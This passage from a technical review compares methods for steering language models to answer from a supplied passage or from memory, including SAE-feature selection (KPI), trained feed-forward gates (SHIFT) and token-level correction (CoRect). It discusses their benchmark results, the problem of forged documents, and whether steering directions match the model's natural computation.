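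For a steered feature $u$ and another feature $v$, the rise in step 2 is

$$\bar{\Delta}_{u \to v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a_v^{(u)}(x_n) - a_v(x_n)\right),$$

where $a_v(x_n)$ is the normal activity of $v$ on question $x_n$ and $a_v^{(u)}(x_n)$ is its activity when only $u$ is steered.

For example, suppose four candidates, A, B, C and D, are in different layers. Steering with A raises B, C and D. Steering with B raises C and D, and steering with C raises D. The table shows the number of incoming edges for each candidate, along with invented results for the single-feature test in step 5.

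| Feature | Layer | Edges come from | Incoming edges | Answers changed by this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | none | 0 | 30 |
| B | 26 | A | 1 | 70 |
| C | 28 | A, B | 2 | 120 |
| D | 30 | A, B, C | 3 | 40 |

If KPI keeps the top three features, it removes feature A. Feature C changes the most answers, so its layer, layer 28, is the key layer. KPI also removes feature D because it is in a later layer, which leaves features B and C for the edit.

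D changes few answers but has the most incoming edges, because a later feature has more features before it that can raise it. On Gemma, a candidate in layer 18 can receive edges from nine other candidates, while one in layer 36 can receive them from 189. Zhang and colleagues recognise this bias and use the key-layer step to correct it. They leave out later layers because the edit already affects those layers through the residual stream.

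Building the graph for Gemma took 3.9 hours on one GPU. Using 100 or 200 questions instead of ten left 73% to 87% of the top 15 features unchanged, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on which ten questions the researchers use.

### The features and their strengths

On Gemma-2-9B, KPI selected eight features for Macnoise, with layer 28 as the key layer. It added each feature at 0.9 times its largest activation in Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

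| Layer | Feature number | Largest activation | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 76071 | 33.9 | 30.5 |
| 25 | 39999 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| 25 | 77008 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
| 26 | 7425 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| 27 | 644 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| 27 | 123319 | 31.5 | 28.4 |
| 28 | 9032 | 88.5 | 79.7 |
| 28 | 84485 | 60.3 | 54.3 |

For NQ-Swap, it selected eleven features, six of which are in the table, and used the same multiplier. On Llama-3-8B, it used ten features with a multiplier of 1.2 for Macnoise, and fifteen with a multiplier of 0.9 for NQ-Swap. On Llama-3.1-8B, it used ten features for each dataset, with a multiplier of 1.5 for Macnoise and 1.3 for NQ-Swap.

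Editing fewer features does not necessarily change the activation less. Zhang and colleagues say that a small set of features needs a large steering strength, and these strengths are close to or above the highest recorded activations.

KPI only adds features, in the same amounts on every prompt, so its edit in each layer is a fixed steering vector whose direction comes from the SAE. When Zhao and colleagues made SpARE's edit independent of the prompt, the edit barely changed the answers. KPI's success suggests that the choice of features or their strengths caused this weak effect, not the use of a fixed edit.

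### Results on questions where the model ignored the passage

Zhang and colleagues also ran KPI and STA (Steering Target Atoms) in the previous section's test of switching answers from memory to context. Wang, Xu and colleagues developed STA in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) and tested it mainly on making models' outputs safer. STA selects features that are more active on average, and active more often, in the desired examples, then adds them as a fixed vector.

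The table adds both methods to the earlier results, which are percentages of answers switched on test sets of 200 questions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Demonstrations | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
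| Context-aware decoding | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

KPI has the highest rate in every column. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18% over the best earlier method. KPI beats SpARE by about 10 percentage points on average. Excluding Gemma on Macnoise, where the gain is almost 33 points, the average is 5.6 points. On Llama-3-8B with NQ-Swap, KPI leads by 4.0 points, but its results have a deviation of 4.3.

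SpARE and KPI differ in the layers they edit as well as the features they use. SpARE's settings for Gemma skip layers 26 to 28, which contain five of KPI's eight features for Macnoise. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 and KPI edits only later ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low Macnoise score with Gemma to its choice of layers, and argue that editing many features at once makes the important layers hard to find. That may be right, but running SpARE on KPI's layers would show how much of the gain comes from using fewer features.

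STA's settings may also have contributed to its low scores. It used SpARE's layers, and its multiplier for Gemma was 20 on Macnoise and 65 on NQ-Swap, compared with 2 for both Llama models. In Liu and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, the two methods were nearly equal. STA scored 70.0% and SpARE 69.7% on Llama-2-7B, while STA scored 58.9% and SpARE 59.8% on Gemma-2-2B.

### How the choice of test questions changes the score

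SpARE's 68.8% on Llama-3-8B isn't directly comparable with the 77.7% that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQ-Swap questions regardless of how the unedited model had answered them, while Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions that the unedited model had answered from memory.

Zhao and colleagues' baseline rates for Llama-3-8B, 42.7% context answers and 26.6% memory answers, show how much this matters. An edit that did nothing would score 42.7% on their test and about zero on Zhang and colleagues'. If an edit switched 68.8% of the memory answers and changed nothing else, its score on the full set would be

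$$42.7 + 0.688 \times 26.6 \approx 61.0\%.$$

The same edit could therefore be reported as a success rate of 69% or 61%, or as a gain of 18 points. The full set also includes outputs that matched neither answer, and an edit can turn these into context answers. An edit could also spoil answers that already came from the passage, which the filtered test would not detect.

The scoring also differs, because Zhang and colleagues tell their judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, to accept "1941" when the expected answer is "March 28, 1941", which Zhao and colleagues' exact matching would reject. Zhang and colleagues say some rates are above zero even without an edit because the judge is not fully consistent.

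Zhang and colleagues steer only towards context. They exclude features that favour memory from their candidates, so their results cannot show whether KPI would steer towards memory better than SpARE, which often fails at it.

### Questions without a conflict, and a new dataset

When the passage supported the memory answer, accuracy with KPI was between 95.0% and 99.2%. It was highest for Gemma on NQ-Swap, where accuracy with SpARE was lowest. On Macnoise, the two methods tied on Gemma, even though KPI switched far more answers when the passage and memory conflicted.

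KPI may have an advantage in this check. Zhang and colleagues report rejecting the most effective steering strength for KPI in some settings because it had worse side effects, and they describe no such adjustment for SpARE. The check also uses only passages that support the right answer, so it can detect damage to the model's ability to answer but not a tendency to trust every passage.

FaithEval is a harder test because the features and strengths come from the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues also used all of its questions, including those where the unedited model already followed the passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the passage.

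| Model | No edit | KPI with NQ-Swap settings | KPI with Macnoise settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7 | 58.1 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0 | 60.5 | 61.4 |

KPI helped in all six cases, but only by 6 to 13 points, while SpARE made both Llama models much worse. With its NQ-Swap settings, KPI switched 79.3% of Gemma's memory answers on NQ-Swap. Gemma did not follow the passage on 48% of FaithEval questions, so the same success rate there would have added about 38 points. KPI added 8.5. Either the edit transfers only partly to FaithEval, or many of those errors have causes other than answering from memory.

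### What incoming edges show

An edge from $u$ to $v$ is causal evidence only that steering with $u$ raises $v$. The number of edges into $v$ therefore measures how many candidates affect $v$, but not whether $v$ affects the answer.

Some edges may also appear only because adding the vector for one feature activates a later feature with a similar direction, which can happen even if the layers in between do nothing. Zhang and colleagues found features in neighbouring layers whose directions closely resemble that of a key feature in layer 28. Adding the key feature's own direction in earlier layers also worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. They conclude that the similar features work by putting the key feature's pattern directly into the residual stream. If so, a feature could have many edges because several candidates are near-copies of it.

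Such features might be easy to steer with for the same reason. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares isolated features with "crowded" ones, whose directions have many close neighbours in the SAE. In its example, the crowded feature needed a much lower steering strength than the isolated one to change whether a model refused a request. If incoming edges tend to identify crowded features, KPI could find effective directions without finding the points that determine whether the unedited model uses context or memory.

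The single-feature tests and attention measurements provide better evidence of an effect on the answer. Steering with the key feature in layer 28 increased attention to the context answer in most heads of the next key layer. A feature with high mutual information but a weak steering effect produced smaller increases and more decreases. An effective feature in layer 24 reduced attention to the answer in many heads of the very next layer but increased it in later layers, so it may work by activating other features first.

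KPI relies on both the single-feature tests and the graph, and it's unclear how much the graph contributes. On Gemma, the eight selected features worked better together than any one alone. To isolate the value of incoming edges, researchers could compare KPI's features with a same-sized set chosen only by how many answers each feature switches.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) select features by their effect on the output. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely, and find that few features do both well. To test a feature, they amplify it on a neutral prompt and check whether the words associated with its direction become more likely. Removing features that scored low on this test raised Gemma-2-9B-it's result on a general steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer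 20.

That exact test would not suit knowledge conflicts, because the context answer is "London" on one prompt and "Taiwan" on another. A feature that makes the model answer from the passage does not have to make any particular word more likely. KPI's fifth step applies the same idea to knowledge conflicts by counting switched answers.

Liu and colleagues offer a different remedy for poor rankings. They argue that SAEs often split one concept across several similar features, some of which rank too low to be selected. Their method therefore adds close neighbours of the top-ranked features, at reduced strength. On NQ-Swap, this raised SpARE's success from 69.7% to 71.3% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 59.8% to 60.1% on Gemma-2-2B. When the task was reducing toxic output instead, keeping only the core features did worse than the original selection, so discarding features does not always help, even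 when the ranking is poor.

### Does the weak result on Llama-3.1-8B come from the SAE?

On NQ-Swap, KPI switched only 50.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the lowest of its six results. The selected features were also less effective individually on NQ-Swap than on Macnoise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAE steering depends on the quality of the SAE.

The dependence is plausible, because KPI can only use directions the SAE has learned. But the SAE was the same for both datasets, so its overall quality cannot explain why the features worked better on Macnoise. The SAE might represent activations from NQ-Swap prompts less well, or the method might have selected worse features for NQ-Swap. To select features, Zhang and colleagues calculated mutual information from 1,000 examples of each kind of answer for Macnoise but only 200 for NQ-Swap.

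Results from the two methods that don't use an SAE somewhat support that explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations and context-aware decoding did about equally well on both datasets, while STA, SpARE and KPI all did worse on NQ-Swap. But the success rates without an SAE were only about 15%, which may be too low to show a difference in difficulty.

The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and the other models is even harder to attribute, because each model has its own SAEs. Llama's SAEs may be worse, or the model itself may be harder to steer. When Lou and colleagues steered four instruct models towards context with a dense vector, without SAEs, the Llama-3.1-8B version gained least on both datasets. Training two SAEs of different quality on the same model and running KPI with each would separate the two explanations.

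KPI also needs SAEs for consecutive layers, which limits the models it can be used with. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable set for models with 70 billion parameters or more and considered training one too expensive.

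## Deciding when and how strongly to intervene

KPI pushes every prompt towards the passage. SpARE adjusts the size of its edit to each prompt, but someone still has to choose the direction in advance. No fixed direction works if some documents are wrong, because an edit towards context makes the model repeat false claims from documents more often, and an edit towards memory makes it ignore corrections.

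Even an edit that always works is only as accurate as the source it favours. Suppose the passage is right in a share $p$ of conflicts and memory is right in the rest. An edit that always produces the context answer is correct in a share $p$ of cases, and one that always produces the memory answer in a share $1-p$. If 70% of conflicting documents are real corrections, perfect steering towards context gives 70% correct answers. A rule that chooses a source for each input has to pick the right one more than 70% of the time to be worth using.

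Large models need such a rule too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites tests in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that require memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when plausible text contradicted its stored knowledge. In *Task Matters*, less plausible passages did less harm on such tasks. This sensitivity to plausibility gives models some protection against clumsy falsehoods but little against well-written ones.

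One option is to intervene only when the passage conflicts with the model's memory, which Zhao and colleagues could detect from activations in the middle layers. That could prevent some of the damage that SpARE did on questions where the two agreed. But a detector only shows that the passage and memory differ, so it can't distinguish a passage that corrects the model's memory from a forged one.

### How SHIFT scales the feed-forward blocks

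In *Shift*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train small gates that use the model's activations to set the size of the edit. Each layer has one gate, which controls how much of the feed-forward block's output enters the residual stream. They chose these blocks for their likely role in storing facts. The model's original weights stay frozen.

At each token position, the gate reads the residual stream just after the attention block has added its output. Calling this vector $\tilde{h}_l$ and the feed-forward output $m_l$, the rule is

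$$g_l = \lambda\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_l^\top \tilde{h}_l + b_l), \qquad h_l = \tilde{h}_l + g_l m_l.$$

The weights $w_l$ and the number $b_l$ are learned. Li and colleagues set $\lambda = 2$, so $g_l$ lies between 0 and 2. Values below 1 weaken the block's contribution and values above 1 strengthen it. Both $w_l$ and $b_l$ start at zero, so every gate initially equals 1 and the model's behaviour is unchanged.

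For example, let $\tilde{h}_l = (1, 3)$ and $m_l = (2, -1)$. With the gate at 1, the layer's output is $(3, 2)$. If $w_l^\top \tilde{h}_l + b_l$ is about $-1.1$, the gate falls to 0.5 and the output becomes $(2, 2.5)$. If it is about $+1.1$, the gate rises to 1.5 and the output becomes $(4, 1.5)$. Unlike a steering vector, the gate cannot add a direction that the block did not produce. It also scales the block's whole output at that position, including anything unrelated to the stored fact.

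Each gate has one weight per dimension of the residual stream, plus $b_l$. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is $32 \times 4{,}097 = 131{,}104$ trainable numbers, or 0.0016% of the model. The largest share among the six models tested was 0.0048%, for Qwen3-0.6B, so the claim of under 0.01% holds. Although the gates have few parameters, they act in every layer and at every token, while KPI changes only a few layers. Running them also requires changes to the software, and the code that Li and colleagues released includes a patch for vLLM, a program for running language models.

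### What the gates learn from

The training questions come from MRQA, a 2019 collection of question-answering datasets that includes Natural Questions. Li and colleagues ask the model each question five times without a passage and keep the question if the same answer appears at least three times. They then build one of two kinds of example:

- If the memory answer is correct, they add a retrieved passage on a similar topic that does not contain it. The gates earn a reward when the model still gives the memory answer.
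- If the memory answer is wrong, they add the original passage, which supports the correct answer. The gates earn a reward when the model gives that answer.

For Qwen3-8B, this produced 7,049 training examples of the first kind and 7,216 of the second. The prompt for both kinds tells the model to answer from the background information, so the gates have to counteract that instruction in about half of the examples.

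The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A response earns up to 1 point for putting its answer in the required format and another for matching the correct answer exactly. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -J_{\text{GRPO}} + \beta L_{\text{ref}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\left(\lVert w_l\rVert^2 + b_l^2\right),$$

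where $n$ is the number of layers. $L_{\text{ref}}$ penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities, and the last term keeps the gates close to 1.

The weak point is that a passage can count as wrong because it lacks the correct answer, even if it doesn't state a false one. For a question about the capital of Sweden, a passage about Swedish rivers could qualify. The gates might therefore learn to detect whether the passage answers the question rather than whether its claims are true. They could also learn to detect how well the model knows the fact, because every example that rewards the memory answer uses a question the model can answer. Neither signal helps much when a document clearly contradicts something the model learned well.

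Some labels may even be outdated. If a fact has changed since 2019, a recent model may have learned the new answer while the dataset still has the old one, as could happen with the Buffalo Bills question in Natural Questions. Training would then reward the model for relying on the outdated passage.

### SHIFT's results

The main test uses six MRQA datasets with their original passages, which support the correct answer. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the six datasets. F1 measures word overlap between the output and the correct answer.

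| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question without a passage | 7.3 | 31.0 |
| Passage, no edit | 49.7 | 75.1 |
| CtrlA | 26.2 | 55.0 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.0 | 69.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.2 | 75.4 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 54.7 | 75.4 |
| SHIFT | 61.2 | 76.3 |

CtrlA uses internal signals to determine when to retrieve text, CK-PLUG adjusts the output probabilities, and Knowledgeable-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train the model to resist misleading passages. SHIFT has the highest average on both models, but on Qwen3-8B its average is only 1.2 points above that of the unedited model. Li and colleagues call the method SPARK in another version of the work. The F1 score for Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions is 73.5 in one version and 71.6 in the other, and this 1.9-point difference is larger than the average gain.

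Some of the improvement comes from better formatting. On three of the datasets, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 without gates and 69.1 with them. Gates rewarded only for format raised the average to 65.2, more than half of the gain. Llama-3.2-3B's improvement also comes partly from formatting. Over three datasets, the gates raised its exact-match rate by 6.7 points, but the share of outputs containing the correct answer by only 0.6 points.

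Gates work better when they depend on the activation. When Li and colleagues replaced each gate with a learned constant, the averages on the same three datasets were 60.2 for Qwen3-1.7B and 78.3 for Qwen3-8B, almost the same as with no gates. The full gates averaged 65.2 and 79.0 with supervised training, and 69.1 and 79.2 with reinforcement learning.

The more relevant test separates questions by which source is right. Averaged over the six datasets, Qwen3-8B had these F1 scores:

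| Which source is right | No edit | Knowledgeable-R1 | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Memory only | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
| Passage only | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

The gates gained 11.5 points where the model should rely on memory and lost nothing where it should rely on the passage, as a usable control should. No fixed edit in the earlier sections did both. However, Li and colleagues built the wrong passages the same way as those for training, so the gates may have succeeded by recognising passages that don't answer the question.

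The results on ConFiQA, which counts an answer as correct when it agrees with the benchmark's false passage, support that interpretation. On Qwen3-8B, the gates raised exact matches from 27.2% to 28.6% on the QA part, from 21.3% to 30.3% on MR and from 18.5% to 21.1% on MC. Better formatting could explain some of this, but there is no sign that the gates made the model reject false claims. The same method helped with wrong passages from MRQA but produced more false answers on ConFiQA.

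Li and colleagues also checked whether the gate values differ between conflicts where memory is right and conflicts where the passage is right. On 1,200 questions, a logistic regression on the gates of Qwen3-8B distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.832 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe on the unedited model's activations would be a better baseline than the AUC of 0.500 before training, when all the gates equal 1 and contain no information. The unedited model already has feed-forward neurons that respond differently to the two kinds of conflict, mostly in later layers. The gates tended to move further from 1 in layers with more of these neurons (correlation 0.768).

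Li and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Across six models, the gates lowered accuracy most on Qwen3-1.7B, from 60.2% to 59.0%. On the two 8B models, they changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-1.7B's weights lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points. MMLU supplies no retrieved passages, so these results mainly show that the gates leave the model's knowledge intact when it has nothing else to rely on.

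### Correcting one token at a time with CoRect

*CoRect* needs no training data. It assumes that the passage is right and that some feed-forward blocks overwrite its content with memorised facts. Each time the model generates a token, the method chooses a target token that the passage seems to support, then removes whatever the feed-forward blocks contribute against it:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, and again on the instruction alone, without the question or the passage.
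2. Apply the logit lens to the last $k$ layers of both runs. For each possible token $y$, calculate how much more likely the full prompt makes it:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l}\left[\log P_l(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log P_l(y \mid \text{instruction})\right].$$

3. Take the tokens with the highest scores and add a bonus for those that appear in the passage and receive a lot of attention in the last layer. The token with the highest total, after rescaling the two scores, becomes the target.
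4. Find the layers whose feed-forward output $m_l$ lowers the target's score. If $o$ is the vector that converts the final residual stream into that score, these are the layers where $m_l^\top o < 0$. In each of them, add the correction

$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{m_l^\top o}{\lVert o\rVert^2}\,o.$$

For example, if $o = (0, 2)$ and $m_l = (3, -2)$, then $m_l^\top o = -4$ and $\lVert o\rVert^2 = 4$. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction is $(0, 2)$, and the block's output becomes $(3, 0)$. It no longer lowers the target's score, and the rest of the output is unchanged. With $\alpha = 2$, the output would be $(3, 2)$, which raises the target's score. On Natural Questions, $\alpha = 1$ worked best.

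Removing opposition to the target also worked better than simply outputting the target. In one example, where the answer is Cliff Richard, forcing the target tokens produced "Ciff Richard", while removing the opposition produced the right spelling. The target can therefore be slightly wrong without ruining the answer.

The comparison in step 2 mixes the passage's influence with the question's, because the second run omits both. A question about the capital of France could therefore raise the scores of both "Paris" and "London". The link between the target and the passage comes mainly from the attention bonus. Context-aware decoding, by contrast, keeps the question in both runs.

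A negative $m_l^\top o$ also does not show that a block is retrieving a memorised fact. The block might lower the scores of "London" and "Paris" equally, for reasons unrelated to either. *CoRect* compares its selected layers with those identified by a causal test, which restores a layer's normal activation in a disrupted run and checks whether the correct token becomes less likely. The method found over 70% of the layers identified by the test. This is evidence that the selected layers make the correct answer less likely, but not that they do so by supplying the memory answer.

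*CoRect* is also slower than ordinary generation because it needs an extra run for every generated token. Choosing the target requires results from the last layers, so correcting earlier layers probably means repeating part of the main run too. Storing and reusing intermediate results reduces this extra computation but does not eliminate it. SHIFT's gates add little computation in comparison, since each needs only one weighted sum per token.

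### CoRect's results on questions and summaries

The table shows the percentage of exact matches before and after the correction. The average covers six datasets, including TabMWP, which requires calculations from tables.

| Model | Natural Questions | NQ-Swap | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.5 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 80.2 | 66.9 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 → 71.2 | 60.7 → 79.3 | 63.1 → 68.5 |
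| Mistral-7B | 46.3 → 56.3 | 44.5 → 70.4 | 47.3 → 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 44.2 → 49.0 | 49.3 → 76.5 | 40.1 → 53.5 |

*CoRect* improved every model's results on both original and altered passages. On three of the four models, the gain on NQ-Swap was at least 18 points. But the expected answer in these tests always comes from the supplied material, so they do not involve choosing a source. On NQ-Swap, the gains mean the models repeated false answers more often.

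Summarisation suits the method better, since a summary should agree with its source document. The tests used Llama-3-8B and AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement with the source. The score rose from 91.5 to 92.9 on CNN/DailyMail and from 77.7 to 83.3 on XSum, two collections of news articles. The largest gain, from 43.7 to 69.5, was on TofuEval, which asks for summaries about a particular topic. The improvement there was similar for main and marginal topics. These results suggest that *CoRect*'s effect extends beyond short answers, the only outputs on which many of the edits in earlier sections have been tested.

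Li and colleagues had less success when they ran *CoRect* on the MRQA datasets. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's average F1 from 56.0 to 60.8 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 61.0. They were testing a rival method that uses different settings for different tasks, so poor tuning may have contributed to the drop. Still, a loss of 14 points on passages that support the correct answer suggests the method does not transfer reliably to new models.

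### A genuine document and a forged one

Suppose a model learned in training that Ana Ruiz directs a museum. A user supplies a press release announcing Tom Berg as the new director and asks who runs the museum. The press release may be genuine and the model's memory out of date, or it may be forged and Ruiz may still be the director.

If the prompts in two cases have the same wording, the model's activations are also the same, so any rule that depends only on the prompt and the model's weights must make the same edit in both. A better probe, a larger gate or a more accurate SAE could not separate the two cases.

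Forgeries usually contain clues, such as an implausible date or a mismatched name, but *CoRect* has no step that uses them to judge the passage. It would probably choose "Tom" as its target in both cases, because that token appears in the passage and the full prompt raises its probability. The correction would then help the user with the genuine press release and mislead the one with the forgery.

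SHIFT could in principle learn to use these clues, because its gates take the residual stream as input and its training rewards answers from both sources. But most of its training examples probably contain nothing like the forged press release. The available signals are whether the passage answers the question and how well the model has memorized the fact about Ruiz, and both are the same for the two press releases. Going by the ConFiQA results, the gates would more likely strengthen the false answer than prevent it.

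A fair test would pair real updates with false documents of similar style and plausibility, and score the answers for truth. ConFiQA and NQ-Swap include false documents but give the model credit for repeating them. SHIFT scores answers for truth in its test by type of conflict, but the wrong passages in that test may not contain a false claim. If the prompt also gave each document's date and publisher, a gate could use them, but it would still need training examples in which they help predict which source is right.

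## Whether the unedited model uses these directions, and whether they transfer

An edit that changes a model's answer shows that later layers respond to the edit, but not that the model normally chooses between the passage and its memory in the same way. The edit may be far larger than anything in an ordinary run, or it may change the answer through a route the model doesn't otherwise use. A better test is an interchange intervention that transfers only a difference already present between two ordinary runs.

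Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, ran this test by varying how strongly a prompt's wording endorses a false claim. They found directions that carry part of the wording's effect on the model's choice, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B. Directions estimated on one set of questions had much less effect on a different set.

### Steering far outside the natural range

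Two of the same researchers had already compared a steering vector with the natural change it might seem to reproduce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt paired ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by another word to translate. A second version shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The function vector should make the model translate correctly despite the shuffled examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the task was to put verbs into the past tense.

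They scored each edit by how much it favoured the right answer over an alternative. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every layer after it.

| Edit to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its tuned strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
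| Function vector scaled down to the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct prompt's activation, copied at one layer | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same length | 17.5 | −31.6 |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to the natural length, they did almost nothing. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked, but in Qwen a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect there wasn't specific to the task.

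Shih, Winnicki and Darve also subtracted the vector back out at a later layer. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a representation of the task, removing it earlier should have made little difference.

These results come from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The one-layer copy may have failed because the natural information about the task reaches the last token only at later layers, or through several layers at once. The experiment therefore shows that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at the edited layer, but not that this is always the case.

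They also built a case in which the model clearly uses the value they edit. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The edit flips this bit in the activation at a written state but leaves the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same number of dimensions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not happen if the edit only made one particular answer more likely.

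Steering between context and memory passes a looser version of this test whenever the same edit produces "London" with one passage and "Taiwan" with another. The edit must then be making the model use the passage. But a different mechanism might still determine whether an unedited model uses the passage.

### When a learned direction does more than the whole activation

Directions learned by optimisation are especially hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues trained theirs to make the requested answer as likely as possible. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show that such training often finds directions with a larger effect than copying the entire activation from one run into the other. Because copying involves no training, they use its effect to measure what the network itself contributes at that location.

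A two-dimensional example shows how a part can exceed the whole. Suppose the difference between two runs is $(1, 0)$, and the score for the requested answer is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Now take the unit vector halfway between $(1, 0)$ and the diagonal, which is about $(0.92, 0.38)$. The two runs differ by 0.92 along it, so the swap adds

$$0.92 \times (0.92, 0.38) \approx (0.85, 0.35),$$

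and the score rises by about 1.2. The swap has moved the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues described an illusion in which copying the whole activation would have no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat it as an extreme case of a more general problem, in which training for a larger effect selects whatever direction produces one.

In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz also examined locations inside six small models. Copying the whole activation had no clear effect at 4,630 of these locations, but trained directions had a clear effect at 4,300 of those 4,630. Directions computed from differences between averages came much closer to matching the effect of copying the whole activation, with a combined effect 0.88 times as large.

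Minder and colleagues' direction isn't necessarily an artefact. This could be checked by copying the whole residual stream after layer 16 between prompts with opposite instructions and comparing the effect with that of the one-dimensional swap. If the swap had a larger effect, the excess would be due to the training objective and would not be further evidence that the model uses the direction.

### The same false claim with high or low authority

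Shih, Winnicki and Cao avoid this problem by using averages. Their main test uses pairs of prompts about colours that differ only in the stated authority of a claim. One prompt includes "The grass is definitely purple", and the other includes "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". In both, a question about the colour of the grass follows. The model chooses from twelve colours, where "purple" is the context answer and "green" is the memory answer.

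If the researchers had estimated a direction from these two prompts, it could have included the difference between "purple" and "green", because the model often answers them differently. They therefore used prompts in which the claim is true, such as one saying that the grass is definitely green and one reporting a rumour that it is green. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the last token's activations for 200 prompts of each kind and took

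$$d_\ell = \mu_{H,\ell} - \mu_{L,\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert},$$

where $H$ and $L$ stand for high and low authority. The vector $d_\ell$ is the average difference, and $s_\ell$ is the same direction with length 1.

Shih and colleagues first used $d_\ell$ as an ordinary steering vector on prompts with false claims. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, adding it at strength 4 on low-authority prompts raised the rate of context answers from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting it at strength 3 on high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 0.90 to 0.06. Random vectors of the same length had smaller effects.

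On 76% of prompts, the colour named in the passage gained more than any of the other eleven, so the vector does not simply favour one colour. The effect also extends beyond the contrast between "definitely" and "unverified rumor". The researchers estimated separate directions from the source's credibility, the evidence it cited and the degree of consensus, and these directions worked on one another's prompts in both Qwen and Llama. First-person confidence was the exception. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered unedited Qwen's rate of context answers by only about 0.01, and the direction from that contrast had little effect.

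Steering at strengths of 3 and 4 moves the activation three or four times as far as the average difference between high and low authority. This is much closer to the natural range than a factor of 77, but it doesn't show what a shift of ordinary size would do.

### Exchanging natural values

To find out, Shih and colleagues exchanged values between matched prompts that make the same false claim, using the same kind of swap that Minder and colleagues used for training. With $z = s_\ell^\top h$ for the coordinate along the authority direction, a low-authority prompt receives its high-authority partner's value by the rule

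$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s_\ell,$$

and the reverse swap gives the high-authority prompt its partner's lower value. They make the swap at eight layers, every second one from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama, and let the model recompute everything in between. The inserted values always come from unedited runs.

No one has trained $s_\ell$ to change the answer, so most of the movement along it should reflect how the change in authority affects the activation.

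The result is a *gap closure*. Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the rates of context answers in ordinary runs with high and low authority. Let $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ be the rate for low-authority prompts with high-authority values, and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ the rate for the reverse swap. Then

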